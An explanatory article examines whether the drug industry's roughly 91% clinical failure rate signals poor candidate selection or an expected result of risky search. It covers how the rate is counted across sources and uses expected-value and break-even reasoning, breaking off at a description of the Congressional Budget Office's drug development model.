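# Is the Drug Industry's High Clinical Failure Rate a Problem or an Expected Feature of Risky Search?

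## The dispute over the drug industry's failure rate

About nine in ten of the drug candidates that companies test in people never reach the market. Researchers call this share the clinical failure rate, or clinical attrition. Some people in and around the industry take it as a sign that companies choose candidates poorly and waste large sums testing them. Others think that a search for something rare and very valuable should fail most of the time, and that an industry with few failures would be passing over risky candidates worth testing.

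The dispute dates back to at least 2015, when London and Kimmelman, in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure*, objected to commentators who treated high attrition as waste. It came up again in July 2026, when the chemist Derek Lowe called the rate appalling on his blog and some of his readers disagreed.

### From candidate to approved drug

A drug candidate is a substance that a company has chosen to develop as a treatment for a disease. Most projects start from a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that seems to drive the disease. Chemists screen thousands of substances, sometimes millions, for a few that act on the target, then alter the best of them to make them more potent or less toxic. Tests in cell cultures, computer models and animals follow. Nearly all the substances are dropped before human trials, and these early losses do not count towards the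 clinical failure rate. The process from screening to pharmacy can take over a decade and cost more than a billion dollars, according to the American Physiological Society's *A Billion Dollar Gamble* (2025).

Trials in people usually run in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the candidate to a small group, typically a few dozen healthy volunteers, though cancer trials usually enroll patients. They look mainly for harm, and they measure what dose people can tolerate and how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Phelan (2026), in *It Is Time To Require Human-Relevant Efficacy Evidence Before First-In-Human Trials*, points out that under US rules the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on safety when it reviews a Phase I proposal. For later phases, the agency also checks that the trials are good enough to show whether the drug works. Companies do gather evidence of likely benefit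 before Phase I, much of it from animals, but they do not have to convince the FDA with it. Dementia Researcher's *When drug discovery fails scientists share their frustrations with the process* describes BIIB078, a treatment for an inherited form of the nerve disease ALS, which had looked promising in the laboratory but failed in Phase I.

Phase II is the first serious test of whether the candidate helps patients, and at what dose. It commonly involves up to a few hundred people with the disease. The original idea about the target often turns out to be wrong at this stage. A drug can act on its target exactly as intended while the patients get no better, because the target mattered less to the disease than researchers thought.

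In Phase III, researchers compare the candidate drug with a placebo or the standard treatment, usually in hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned patients. Trials of this size can detect a modest benefit and some of the rarer side effects. They supply most of the evidence for approval and cost the most. A drug can still fail unexpectedly at this late stage. In July 2026, BioWorld's *Ionis AZ shares down on unexpected Wainua flop in cardiomyopathy* reported that Wainua had missed the main outcome of a Phase III trial in heart disease caused by a misfolded protein, even though it lowered the level of the protein. Doctors were already prescribing the drug for nerve damage with the same cause.

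Regulatory review comes last. The company sends its results to an agency such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency. Reviewers there judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms for a stated indication (the disease or patient group it is for). They also check that the company can manufacture the drug with consistent quality. If the reviewers are satisfied, the company may sell the drug for that indication.

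"Failure" covers every candidate that enters Phase I and never gets this permission, at any stage and for any reason. A candidate counts as a failure even when a well-run trial correctly shows that it doesn't work. Companies also abandon candidates because a rival developed a similar drug first or because the money ran out. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 77% of failures to biological causes, chiefly lack of benefit and toxicity. The rest were due to commercial decisions or undisclosed reasons.

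### Expected value

Whether something that will probably fail is worth attempting depends on how valuable the possible outcomes are as well as how likely they are. The usual way to weigh the two is to calculate the expected value, by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

A student has a one-in-ten chance of winning a $2,000 scholarship, and applying takes an evening in which she could earn $50. Her expected gain is 0.1 × $2,000 = $200, so after subtracting the lost $50, applying is worth $150 to her on average. If she applies for dozens of scholarships like this one, about nine in ten applications will be rejected, but she will probably still end up with much more money than if she had worked. If the scholarship were worth only $300, her failure rate would still be 90%, but her expected gain would be $30, less than the $50 she could earn, so she should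 work instead.

The $150 is an average over many attempts, and she may not get many. With only five forms, she has a 59% chance of winning nothing (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). A student who can't risk wasting five evenings might reasonably turn down a bet that looks good on average. A small drug company with one or two candidates is in much the same position.

### The exchange of July 2026

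Lowe is a medicinal chemist who works in drug discovery and writes the blog In the Pipeline. In his July post he called the clinical failure rate "the most important single statistic about the drug industry" and described it as "appallingly high". He added a comparison that he uses in talks. What would people think of the car industry if 91% of new designs never made it out of the factory, or of aircraft makers if 91% of new airliner models could not leave the ground? The force of this lies in the thought that competent designers know, before they build, roughly whether the thing will run. (How fair it is depends partly on whether one counts the designs that engineers discard on a computer.)

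The post was prompted by a new paper that tracked the failure rate over six decades. The figures match those in a study by Filipova and colleagues, published on July 21, which put the rate between about 80% and 91% in every decade since the 1960s. The "NAMs" in the study's title are new approach methodologies, tests that use human cells or computer models instead of animals. Filipova and colleagues argue that the long record of failure is a reason to use more of these tests. Several of the researchers disclose that they belong to organizations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it.

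Lowe had been making versions of this complaint for years, including in *Phase II failure rates say a lot about the industry* (Lowe, 2011). He still finds a 91% failure rate appalling, even though he used what amounts to expected-value reasoning in an earlier column for *Chemistry World*. There he considered the chance of success alongside the reward for succeeding and the cost of the trials. He wrote that failure rates approached 95% for cancer and brain diseases, compared with somewhere in the mid-80s for heart and circulatory drugs. If companies cared only about the odds, they would have crowded into the safer field. In fact, few were still working on high blood pressure, where patients already had cheap and effective pills, while Alzheimer's disease kept drawing companies in despite an awful record, because the first effective treatment would be worth so much.

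The Infinite Regress blog post *You can have a "fail fast" mentality* objected that both Lowe and the paper treated the failure rate as plainly bad. It argued that a company can fail fast or aim for a low failure rate, but not both. Failing fast means putting candidates to a decisive test early and dropping the losers quickly. A company that does this will try more doubtful ideas in people, since each one costs less to rule out, and so it will have more failures. Managers who want to lower the rate have an incentive to keep doubtful candidates out of trials.

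A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, went further and suggested that the failure rate might be too low. The commenter reasoned that if one in ten candidates succeeds, researchers must be picking ideas they expect to work about one time in ten and leaving cures with a 1% chance untried. The commenter argued that failed attempts cost society "nearly nothing", while a cure helps people for centuries.

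Other readers in the discussion were not persuaded. One replied that companies would need to charge enormous prices to pay for their failures. The same reader asked why, if any chance at all is worth taking, nobody tests every possible chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The original inference also mistakenly treats an average of 10% as if each candidate had a 10% chance. Nine candidates at 3% and one at 73% have the same average, and an industry with that mixture would already be testing many candidates that were very unlikely to succeed.

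### Three questions behind one number

Much of the dispute comes from people using the same 91% failure rate to answer three different questions. A person could consistently say yes to any of them and no to the others.

One question is whether each attempt is worth making. The student faced the same question with her scholarship form. The answer depends on the odds, the size of the prize and the cost of trying. The Hacker News commenter's conclusion, "try everything", depends on that cost being near zero, a premise Phelan rejects. He argues that patients join trials hoping for a cure, and that the money and patient-years spent on a hopeless drug are lost to a better one. He has a stake in the answer, because he advises companies on the human-based tests that he wants regulators to ask for. The answer also depends on whose costs and gains are counted. A company gains from sales, whereas society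 gains from better health for patients, including those who will take a cheap generic copy decades later. An attempt may therefore be well worth making for society but a bad investment for the company that pays for it.

Whether companies choose their candidates as well as they could is a separate question. An attempt can be worth making and still be worse than the alternatives. Suppose that half of the student's scholarships exclude her subject, and that she could have learned this by reading the rules. Skipping those would have raised her chance per form to 20% and her average gain from $150 to $350. Her original plan still made money, but half the evenings she spent on it were wasted.

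In *Vertex's executive chairman*, Leiden (2026) argues against the belief that pursuing more drug programs brings more successes. When he joined Vertex Pharmaceuticals in 2009, he writes, the company had spent two decades on 20 programs and produced one breakthrough product, which a competitor's drug soon made obsolete. Its scientists had generally hit their targets but had picked the wrong ones. Vertex then confined itself to diseases where genetic evidence or the effects of existing drugs had already linked the target to the illness, and it now reports success in over 70% of its trials. Leiden is praising his own company, though, and one firm's record can't show how many such targets remain for other companies.

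In another *Chemistry World* column, however, Lowe blamed most failures on mysterious flaws "that no one could have seen coming". If that is right, a high failure rate is poor evidence of bad choices. London and Kimmelman identify another source of failure that would affect even careful researchers. Researchers take forward the candidates with the most impressive early results, and some of those results are impressive by luck, so the effects tend to shrink in the next trial. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

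Even people who agree that companies choose drug candidates poorly disagree about which step is to blame. *Industry survey challenges the 90% failure rate of animal tests*, from the European Animal Research Association (EARA), points out that companies select candidates with cell cultures and computer models as well as animals, and that the overall failure rate doesn't show which method was at fault. EARA advocates for animal research, so it has a stake in this question, as does the other side. Santoro (2026), writing in the magazine *ProMarket*, accepts that artificial intelligence has transformed the search for molecules, but argues that the search was never the expensive or failure-prone part of making a medicine.

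Whether the industry is getting better is a separate question, and the failure rate in any one year does little to answer it. Filipova and colleagues find no detectable improvement since the 1960s, which sounds like stagnation. One Hacker News reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Drug makers presumably went after the easy targets first, the reader argued, so the failure rate should have risen, and a steady rate may mean that the science has kept pace with harder problems. Similarly, a student could win one scholarship in ten every year while moving up from small local awards to national ones.

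In a letter to the journal that published the study, Groenen suggested that steady attrition reflects an "economic equilibrium" produced by fail-fast strategies, rising regulatory standards and harder biology. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) replied in *Six decades of evidence* that such forces may contribute, but that an equilibrium does not by itself explain why most of the reported failures occurred because the drugs did not work or were not safe.

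## How the failure rate is counted

The 91% failure rate that Lowe calls appalling means that a candidate entering Phase I has a 9% chance of eventually reaching the market, known as its likelihood of approval. Other researchers' estimates range from under 7% to over 25%, according to Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. Some of this spread reflects real differences between periods, diseases and companies, but much of it comes from how researchers count.

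### Following drugs or multiplying phases

The most direct method is to follow a cohort. Researchers list every candidate that entered Phase I in a given year, wait until companies have either won approval for each one or dropped it, and divide the approvals by the total. The drawback is that a finished cohort shows how well companies were choosing candidates a decade or more ago. Schuhmacher and colleagues put the usual time from first human trial to approval at eight to ten years, and some drugs take longer.

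Most recent estimates use a quicker method, which multiplies the phase transition rates together. A phase transition rate is the share of candidates in one phase that go on to the next. A school could similarly estimate its graduation rate by multiplying this year's pass rates for every grade instead of waiting for the new students to finish.

*Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) explains the calculation with an example. Suppose that of 100 drugs in Phase II, 50 move on to Phase III, companies drop 20, and 30 are still in Phase II when the count ends. The transition rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%, because the calculation leaves out the 30 unfinished drugs. Multiplying the rates for every phase and for the regulator's final review gives the likelihood of approval.

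Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, applied this method to the years 2014–2023. The data came from Biomedtracker, a database that Chancellor's employer, Citeline, sells to drug companies and investors. It covered 10,954 programs, where a program means one drug in development for one indication. About 47% of programs passed Phase I, 28% passed Phase II, 55% passed Phase III, and regulators approved 92% of the applications that followed:

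0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Of 1,000 programs that start Phase I at these rates, about 473 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III, 73 reach the application stage and 67 win approval. Phase II has the lowest pass rate, but Phase I produces more than half of the failures (527 out of 933) because every program has to go through it. Phase III and the final review together account for only about 66 failures.

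No actual group of drugs faced exactly these odds, because most drugs in Phase III in 2015 had entered trials years before those then in Phase I. This matters when companies change how they test drugs. Chancellor reports that the Phase I rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to under 40% in 2021–2023. The proposed explanation is that companies now enroll more patients in Phase I and look for early signs of benefit, so that they can drop weak drugs before the expensive trials. If so, Phases II and III should eventually contain better drugs and show higher pass rates. Until then, the multiplied figure would combine the lower Phase I rate with later-phase rates that have not yet risen, making the industry look worse than it is.

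Phase II and Phase III success rates have also fallen, so the later improvement has not appeared so far. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a web summary from Citeline's parent company, adds that Phase I is still largely a safety test, so earlier checks for benefit can't fully explain the drop.

The method also doesn't handle trials that combine two phases or drugs that skip one well, and both have become more common, as Schuhmacher and colleagues point out. Biomedtracker's analysts work largely from press releases, investor calls and medical meetings, and companies publicize late trials more than early ones. Hay and colleagues therefore expected the database to miss some drugs that companies quietly dropped after Phase I, which would make the success rate look too high.

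### One drug, several attempts

Companies often test the same drug against several diseases, and researchers have to decide whether to count that as one attempt or many. Hay and colleagues imagine an antibody that a company tests in four types of cancer. All four programs reach Phase III, three fail there, and the FDA approves the drug for the fourth cancer. The success rate is 100% if researchers count by drug and 25% if they count by indication.

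Hay and colleagues' data on 4,451 drugs from 2003 to 2011 gave a likelihood of approval of 10.4% when they counted every indication, and 15.3% when they counted only each drug's lead indication, meaning the one furthest along in development. The 15.3% figure is close to a best case, because if the lead indication fails while another is still in trials, the database relabels the other as the lead. Non-lead indications had only a 4.9% chance, partly because the best ones were reclassified as leads. Another reason, Hay and colleagues suggest, is that companies start with the disease where the scientific case is strongest and try more speculative uses later.

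People who say that nine in ten drugs fail are often quoting figures for drug-indication pairs. Counting pairs is useful for measuring how often a set of trials succeeds, since the three failed cancer programs all cost money. Counting drugs is better for finding out how often a new molecule turns out to work for at least one disease, and it gives a failure rate closer to 85% than to 90%. A drop in the failure rate from 90% to 85% means about 50% more successes.

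The failure rate also depends on what researchers count as a new drug. In the same data, entirely new molecules had a 7.5% likelihood of approval across all indications. The figure was 14.6% for biologics, which are drugs such as antibodies and enzymes, usually made with living cells. It was 20% for products that were mostly new versions or combinations of approved drugs, as one might expect when the active ingredient is already known to work. Including these products gives a lower failure rate than counting only new molecules.

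The failure rate also depends on which companies are counted. Of the 835 companies in the study by Hay and colleagues, 85% were small biotechnology firms, which tend to work on less proven targets with less experienced teams. Hay and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by DiMasi and colleagues, which covered 50 companies and found a 19% likelihood of approval, counting lead indications only. For drugs that the companies had invented themselves, the figure was 16%. Phase II is the hardest test, so buying drugs that have already passed it tends to raise a company's success rate.

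### Which estimates can be compared

Schuhmacher and colleagues compared the 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022 with the 274 new drugs from those companies that the FDA approved in the same years. This method doesn't require multiplying the success rates of separate phases. It counts each drug as a success at most once, however many diseases the drug goes on to treat.

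The average likelihood of approval across 18 companies was 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. This average gives a small company as much weight as a large one. Dividing all the approvals by all the drugs gives 13.1%. The ranking of companies is uncertain because some had few drugs. Novo Nordisk's rate of 20.7% comes from six approvals out of 29 drugs, and a seventh approval would have raised it to 24%. AbbVie came last even though it owned Humira, an arthritis drug with total sales of nearly $200 billion. Humira went on sale before the count began, and its many later approvals for other diseases didn't count.

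The study doesn't quite follow a cohort of drugs from Phase I to approval either. The 2,092 drugs include those that entered Phase I in 2021, which had almost no chance of approval by the end of 2022. The approvals include drugs that the FDA approved in 2006, which had begun their trials years before the count started. These two errors at least partly offset each other. Large companies also obtained about 65% of their new drugs from outside in 2015–2021, according to the same researchers, so the 14.3% is probably higher partly because the count leaves out other firms' early failures.

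The main estimates include two reports by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the American industry's trade association. Both are based on Biomedtracker. The first covers 2006–2015, and the second covers 2011–2020.

| Source | Years | Likelihood of approval | Unit and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | 10.4% | Drug-indication pairs, 835 companies of all sizes |
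| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | 15.3% | Lead indications only, same companies |
| BIO, first report | 2006–2015 | 9.6% | Drug-indication pairs, industry-wide |
| BIO, second report | 2011–2020 | 7.9% | Drug-indication pairs, 1,779 companies |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | 6.7% | Drug-indication pairs, industry-wide |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | 14.3% | Drugs, first approval only, 18 large companies |

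The figures of 10.4%, 9.6%, 7.9% and 6.7% fall steadily, and they can reasonably be compared because they share a database, a method and a unit. But the periods overlap, and the last two have seven years in common. For the average to drop from 7.9% to 6.7%, the three new years must have been much worse than the three they replaced. Some of the fall could also be due to Biomedtracker getting better at spotting early failures that companies don't announce.

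The 14.3% is most comparable to the 15.3% for lead indications and does not belong in that series. Those two figures are close despite coming from different methods and different sets of companies, which suggests that the unit counted explains much of the gap between 14.3% and 6.7%. The gap therefore does not show that large companies are twice as successful as the industry as a whole.

Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, in *Trends in clinical success rates*, used another database, Pharmaprojects, and found that the likelihood of approval fell from 16.4% in 1996–1999 to 7.5% in 2008–2011, then rose to 11.6% in 2012–2014. The Biomedtracker series shows no such recovery, but its averages cover nine or ten years and could hide a three-year improvement.

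The newest information comes from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. In April 2025, the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* attributed a rise in productivity to a higher success rate in Phase III. A year later, the institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* reported that the improvement had not lasted, as trials took longer and the gaps between them grew by three months. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes success rates across the industry as "holding steady".

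These statements don't conflict, because IQVIA's idea of productivity includes time as well as success. But IQVIA's public summaries give no overall success rate to compare with the 6.7%, so they are at most a weak sign that the fall in the Biomedtracker figures has stopped. The launch of 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025 doesn't show whether it has stopped either, since an industry can launch more drugs with a lower success rate if it tests enough candidates.

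### Cancer and the average

An industry-wide failure rate averages over diseases with very different approval rates. In Chancellor's figures for 2014–2023, programs for blood disorders had a 19.1% likelihood of approval, while cancer programs had 4.7% and respiratory programs 4.5%. The average therefore depends on which diseases companies work on. If they moved from blood disorders to cancer, the overall failure rate would rise even if they were no worse at developing drugs for either.

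Cancer has the most influence on the average because it accounts for so many trials. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that 38% of the trials companies started in 2025 were for cancer. Hay and colleagues found a 6.7% likelihood of approval for cancer drugs and 12.1% for all others, and BIO later found 5.1% and 11.9%.

Hay and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor odds. The FDA usually wants proof that a cancer drug makes patients live longer, which takes a long time to get. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which makes the difference between the groups harder to detect. Tumors grown in mice can be a poor guide to tumors in people. Some cancers have turned out to be several diseases with different causes, so a drug may help only a fraction of the patients in its trial.

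Chancellor argues that the growing weight of cancer is dragging down the overall rate. It probably is, but not by much. Cancer made up 31% of the data in the study by Hay and colleagues, and 0.31 × 6.7% + 0.69 × 12.1% gives their overall figure of 10.4%. Raising cancer's share to 38%, with the same odds for each group, lowers the average only to 10.0%. That is a small part of the fall from 10.4% to 6.7%. (The calculation is rough, because the 31% is a share of phase transitions and the 38% a share of trial starts.)

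Most of the fall seems to have happened within disease areas. Between the 2003–2011 and 2014–2023 data, the likelihood of approval fell from 16.7% to 8.4% for infectious diseases, from 12.7% to 9.3% for autoimmune diseases and from 6.7% to 4.7% for cancer. Changes in how the database sorts diseases might explain some of this, but hardly all of it.

Cancer drugs' reputation for failure also depends on the unit of counting. Companies try cancer drugs against many kinds of tumor, and in the data of Hay and colleagues 56% of cancer programs were for non-lead indications, compared with 28% in other disease areas. When only lead indications are counted, the likelihood of approval for cancer drugs nearly doubles to 13.2%, slightly above the 12.3% for neurology and well above the 8.7% for heart and circulatory disease, the lowest of any area. Heart drugs also do badly when every indication is counted,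 with failure rates of 93% in the earlier data and 94% in the later data.

### The six-decade record

All these estimates start in the 1990s or later. To go back further, Filipova and colleagues searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, in March 2024 for peer-reviewed studies that reported clinical failure rates. They found 25 publications with 60 usable data points. Each data point was the failure rate for a group of drugs over a period of 2 to 16 years. They grouped the data points by decade and averaged each group.

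| Decade | Data points | Mean failure rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s (from 1963) | 14 | 89.7% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| 1970s | 14 | 80.8% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| 1980s | 8 | 79.5% | 68.8% | 84.8% |
| 1990s | 5 | 88.1% | 81.0% | 97.6% |
| 2000s | 11 | 90.7% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 8 | 90.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

The averages give every data point the same weight, although the smallest covers 58 drugs and the largest 21,143. The early studies were mostly company surveys and often covered fewer than 100 drugs. The lowest failure rate, 68.8%, comes from 64 drugs that non-American companies developed between 1983 and 1986. About 20 of those drugs were approved, and three fewer approvals would have raised the rate by nearly five points. American companies had a failure rate of 80.1% in the same years.

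Failure rates can differ even between larger samples. One study found an 89% failure rate for ten American and European firms in 1991–2000, while another found 81% for the ten largest American firms in 1989–2002. That gap is almost as large as the rise in the average failure rate from the 1980s to the 1990s, and the 1990s average is based on only five data points.

The studies also overlap. Few if any of them name their drugs, so the same drug may appear in several, and the 60 data points amount to fewer than 60 independent measurements. Filipova and colleagues did not do a formal meta-analysis, which would have weighted the studies and estimated the uncertainty of the result, yet they write that the failure rate was about 91% in the 2010s "with high certainty". That seems too strong. They point out that industry reports based on Biomedtracker give similar figures, but some of the studies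 they averaged also draw on Biomedtracker. They also acknowledge that Schuhmacher and colleagues found a failure rate well below theirs, 85.7%.

The collection also mixes different ways of counting. Many of the older studies followed each drug's most advanced indication. Later databases such as Biomedtracker can count every indication separately, which raises the failure rate, so part of the apparent rise since the 1980s could come from the change in counting. Some data points also leave out failures at the final review after Phase III. Filipova and colleagues expected these to be marginal, but in the data of Hay and colleagues, regulators turned down about 17% of applications, and ignoring those would have raised the likelihood of approval from 10.4% to 12.5%.

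The record ends in 2017, so it misses most of the recent fall that Chancellor describes. The researchers have ties to groups that oppose animal testing or sell alternatives to it, but they registered their plan in advance, and two reviewers extracted the data independently. Their figure for recent decades is also close to those from a trade association and a data company that have no obvious stake in the debate over animal testing. The ties are more of a concern for explaining the failures than for counting them.

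### Drugs dropped for business reasons

Across 36 datasets, Filipova and colleagues attribute an average of 77% of failures to biology and 23.5% to all other reasons. The two figures add up to slightly more than 100% because some drugs failed for more than one reason. The other reasons include every failure whose cause the company didn't disclose. Some of those drugs surely failed because they didn't work, so 77% may be too low.

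Hay and colleagues counted unexplained failures separately. Among 359 programs that ended in Phase III, 54% failed for lack of benefit, 9% for safety and 18% for commercial reasons, while 19% had no public explanation. Of the failures with a public explanation, 78% were biological (lack of benefit or safety), close to the later study's figure. At the final review, safety was the problem in 31% of 95 failures. Hay and colleagues suggest that these companies thought their drugs were safe enough but misjudged what regulators would accept.

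A drug dropped for strategic reasons counts as a failure under the usual definition. That suits an investor, who has lost the money either way, but someone studying how well laboratory tests predict what happens in patients should leave such drugs out, because the trials never showed whether the drugs worked. The definition also produces odd cases, such as vildagliptin, a diabetes drug approved in Europe. Hay and colleagues counted it as suspended because its maker gave up on it in the United States, and Biomedtracker tracks American approvals.

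The two kinds of reason overlap. Suppose a new cancer drug works about as well as three existing ones, and the company drops it because nobody would buy it. That is a commercial decision, but the company would have decided differently if the drug had worked better. Chancellor notes that many drugs in cancer research imitate a rival's approach, and that only the most distinctive of them have much chance of selling.

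Excluding drugs dropped for business or undisclosed reasons would lower the failure rate only slightly, from 91% to about 89%. Out of 100 candidates, 9 win approval, about 70 fail for biological reasons, and about 21 fail for business or undisclosed reasons. Removing those 21 leaves 79 candidates, of which about 70 failed. This estimate is rough because many of the datasets on reasons for failure cover a single phase. It also assumes that none of the 21 was a biological failure, and the rate would be higher if some were.

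### Cars, airliners and the starting line

Lowe's comparison with cars and airliners raises the same problem of where to start counting. Car makers reject many designs on computers, in wind tunnels and in crash tests of prototypes, and nobody includes these in a national failure rate for cars. The drug failure rate also leaves out substances that companies reject in the laboratory. But entering Phase I is more like testing an early prototype than driving a finished car out of the factory, so the comparison isn't fair.

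The failure rate is lower when counting starts at a later stage of development. In Citeline's figures, it is 93% for programs entering Phase I, 86% for those entering Phase II, 50% for those entering Phase III and 8% for those that reach an application for approval. A car leaving the factory is comparable to an approved drug, because both are ready for sale. Hardly any of the failures in this dispute involve approved drugs.

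Still, Lowe is partly right. The start of Phase III is probably the closest equivalent to a new airliner's first flight, because by then a company has spent years on a drug and has some evidence that it helps patients. About half of the programs that get this far fail. An aircraft maker that had to scrap half of the airliners it had built and flown would soon go out of business. Aircraft makers can calculate beforehand, with some confidence, whether a wing will hold, but no drug company can calculate whether blocking a protein will slow Alzheimer's disease.

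Engineers can also fix a design without starting a new count. When a prototype's brakes fail, they redesign the brakes and test the car again, and if it eventually goes on sale, the whole effort counts as one success. If a chemist alters a molecule after a failed trial, the result is a new candidate that has to start testing from the beginning, and the old one still counts as a failure. A fairer comparison would count every abandoned prototype as a failed car, or count a whole series of related molecules as one drug. Car makers don't publish how many prototypes they abandon, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain.

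## When a small chance of success is worth its cost

Drug companies can stay in business while most of their candidates fail because one successful drug can earn enough to pay for many failures. People who find a 91% failure rate unsurprising usually have this in mind. If a success is worth V and an attempt has probability p of succeeding, the attempt brings in pV on average, so it is worth making when pV is greater than its cost, C. A new drug is worth far more than it costs to test one candidate, so a company can accept a low p. A bet like this, whose possible gain is many times its possible loss, has an asymmetric payoff.

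The break-even probability, which is the lowest acceptable chance of success, is the cost of an attempt (C) divided by the value of an approved drug (V). If an approved drug is worth $2,000 million and an attempt costs $80 million, the break-even probability is 4%. A candidate with a 5% chance brings in $100 million on average, $20 million more than it costs. A candidate with a 3% chance brings in only $60 million on average, so it isn't worth attempting.

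At a 91% failure rate, V must be at least 11 times C for the argument to work, because only about one attempt in 11 succeeds and each approved drug has to cover the cost of all 11. At Chancellor's more recent success rate of 6.7%, V must be at least 15 times C. Testing a drug that would be worth eight times C if approved would lose money on average at either rate.

C also differs between diseases. In his column on risk and reward, Lowe points out that trials of heart drugs tend to be very large, because a new drug has to compete with treatments that already work well. Trials in brain diseases can be just as difficult, because many of these diseases develop slowly and doctors lack good ways to measure whether a patient is improving. Money that a company has already spent in the laboratory doesn't belong in C, since the company can't get it back by canceling the trial. (C is also an average.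 Companies drop most failures before the most expensive trials, so a typical failure costs less than a success.)

### Cheaper trials, more failures

Suppose an industry can choose from 1,130 projects, and any success is worth $2,000 million. These are invented round numbers. The last two columns show each project's average gain or loss, first when an attempt costs $80 million and then when it costs $16 million.

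| Chance of success | Projects | Expected successes | Net gain per project at $80 million | Net gain per project at $16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 | $720 million | $784 million |
| 15% | 20 | 3 | $220 million | $284 million |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | $20 million | $84 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | −$60 million | $4 million |

At $80 million per attempt, the industry should fund the first 130 projects but not the other 1,000. It can expect 12 successes and 118 failures, a failure rate of 90.8%. The successes are worth $24 billion and the attempts cost $10.4 billion, for a net value of $13.6 billion.

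Now suppose that the cost of trials falls to $16 million per project. The break-even probability falls to 0.8%, so all 1,130 projects are worth funding. The industry can expect 22 successes and a net value of $25,920 million, although its failure rate rises to 98.1%. If managers had funded only the original 130 projects to keep the failure rate down, the net value would have been $21,920 million, and patients would have had ten fewer new drugs.

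The opposite happens if trials become more expensive. At $120 million per attempt, the break-even probability is 6%, and only the best 30 projects are worth funding. The failure rate improves to 77%, but the number of new drugs drops from 12 to 7.

### Average and marginal projects

The 130 projects worth funding at $80 million have an average chance of success of 9.2%, but most have only a 5% chance. Those are the marginal projects, the least promising ones still worth funding. To decide whether to fund more projects or fewer, managers need to know the odds of projects near the margin. The failure rate gives them only the average, which ten very good projects can raise a great deal.

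A badly run industry could have the same average failure rate. Suppose it funds the best 30 projects, overlooks all those with a 5% chance of success, and funds 52 of those with a 1% chance. It can expect about 7.5 successes from 82 attempts, so its failure rate is also 90.8%. But it loses an average of $60 million on each of the 52 projects with a 1% chance, and its net value is $8,480 million instead of $13,600 million. Nearly two-thirds of its attempts have a chance of success below break-even, and nobody could tell this from the failure rate.

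Companies also have to guess p, and a small overestimate can make a bad project look like a good one. If the 100 projects that seem to have a 5% chance of success really have a 3% chance, each loses $20 million on average instead of gaining $20 million. The overall failure rate rises only from 90.8% to 92.3%, a change that could easily be due to luck. Such errors are especially likely when researchers know little about a disease. Few drug candidates for these diseases work, and *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* argues that most promising early results for them will be false positives.

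Changes in drug prices give some idea of how many projects are only just worth funding. A price cut lowers V and raises the break-even probability, so companies drop those projects. The Congressional Budget Office (2023), which estimates the effects of laws for the US Congress, projected that a 2022 law reducing some drug prices would lead to 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, out of 1,300. If that is right, few of the projects that would have produced a new drug were only just worth funding.

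The number of drugs lost when V falls depends heavily on how projects' chances of success are distributed. In the example with $80 million trials, cutting V by 10% raises the break-even probability to 4.4% and stops no projects. Cutting it by 25% raises the break-even probability to 5.3%, which stops all 100 projects with a 5% chance and loses 5 of the 12 drugs. CBO's estimates have also changed with its methods. The Office of Health Economics' *Estimating the Impact of U.S. Drug Price-setting Policies on Innovation Is Challenging* describes a test case in which expected revenue fell by 15–25% for the top quarter of drugs. CBO first estimated that this would reduce the number of new drugs by 8%, then raised its estimate to 10% after three technical changes to its model.

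### Why not test every molecule?

The break-even probability explains why nobody tests every possible chain of amino acids. The 20 standard amino acids can form about 10 trillion different chains of ten. Suppose that 1,000 of these chains would make excellent drugs worth $2,000 million each. A chain picked at random would have about a one-in-ten-billion chance of being one of them, so testing it would be worth about 20 cents. Any clinical trial costs more than that. Laboratory tests cost much less than trials, which is why chemists can screen so many substances before trials begin.

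The same calculation applies to the Hacker News commenter's cures with a 1% chance of working. If V is $2,000 million, an attempt is worth making only if it costs less than $20 million. If each attempt costs $80 million, a success would have to be worth more than $8,000 million, which might be true for some diseases.

A trial can also cost a company more than it spends, because money, staff and patients are limited. Suppose that a company in the example has enough staff for only 25 projects. It should choose the ten with a 40% chance of success and 15 of the 20 with a 15% chance. To run a project with a 5% chance, it would have to give up one with a 15% chance, which was worth $220 million after costs. The true cost of the weaker project is therefore $80 million plus the $220 million given up, or $300 million. That raises the break-even probability from 4% to 15%, and the company's best set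 of projects has an expected failure rate of 75%.

Over several years, a company can hire more people and raise more money, but it can't increase the number of patients with a rare disease. Trials sometimes fail because they can't enroll enough people. When several companies want to test drugs on the same small group, a trial with poor odds of success may delay a better one, even if it costs little to run. Volunteers also face risks that don't appear in the company's accounts.

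### Whether companies follow the rule

CBO's own model of drug development uses a version of the pV > C rule. As Adams (2025), in *CBO’s Model of Drug Development*, explains, the model has a company start Phase III if:

chance of success in Phase III × expected revenue > cost of Phase III

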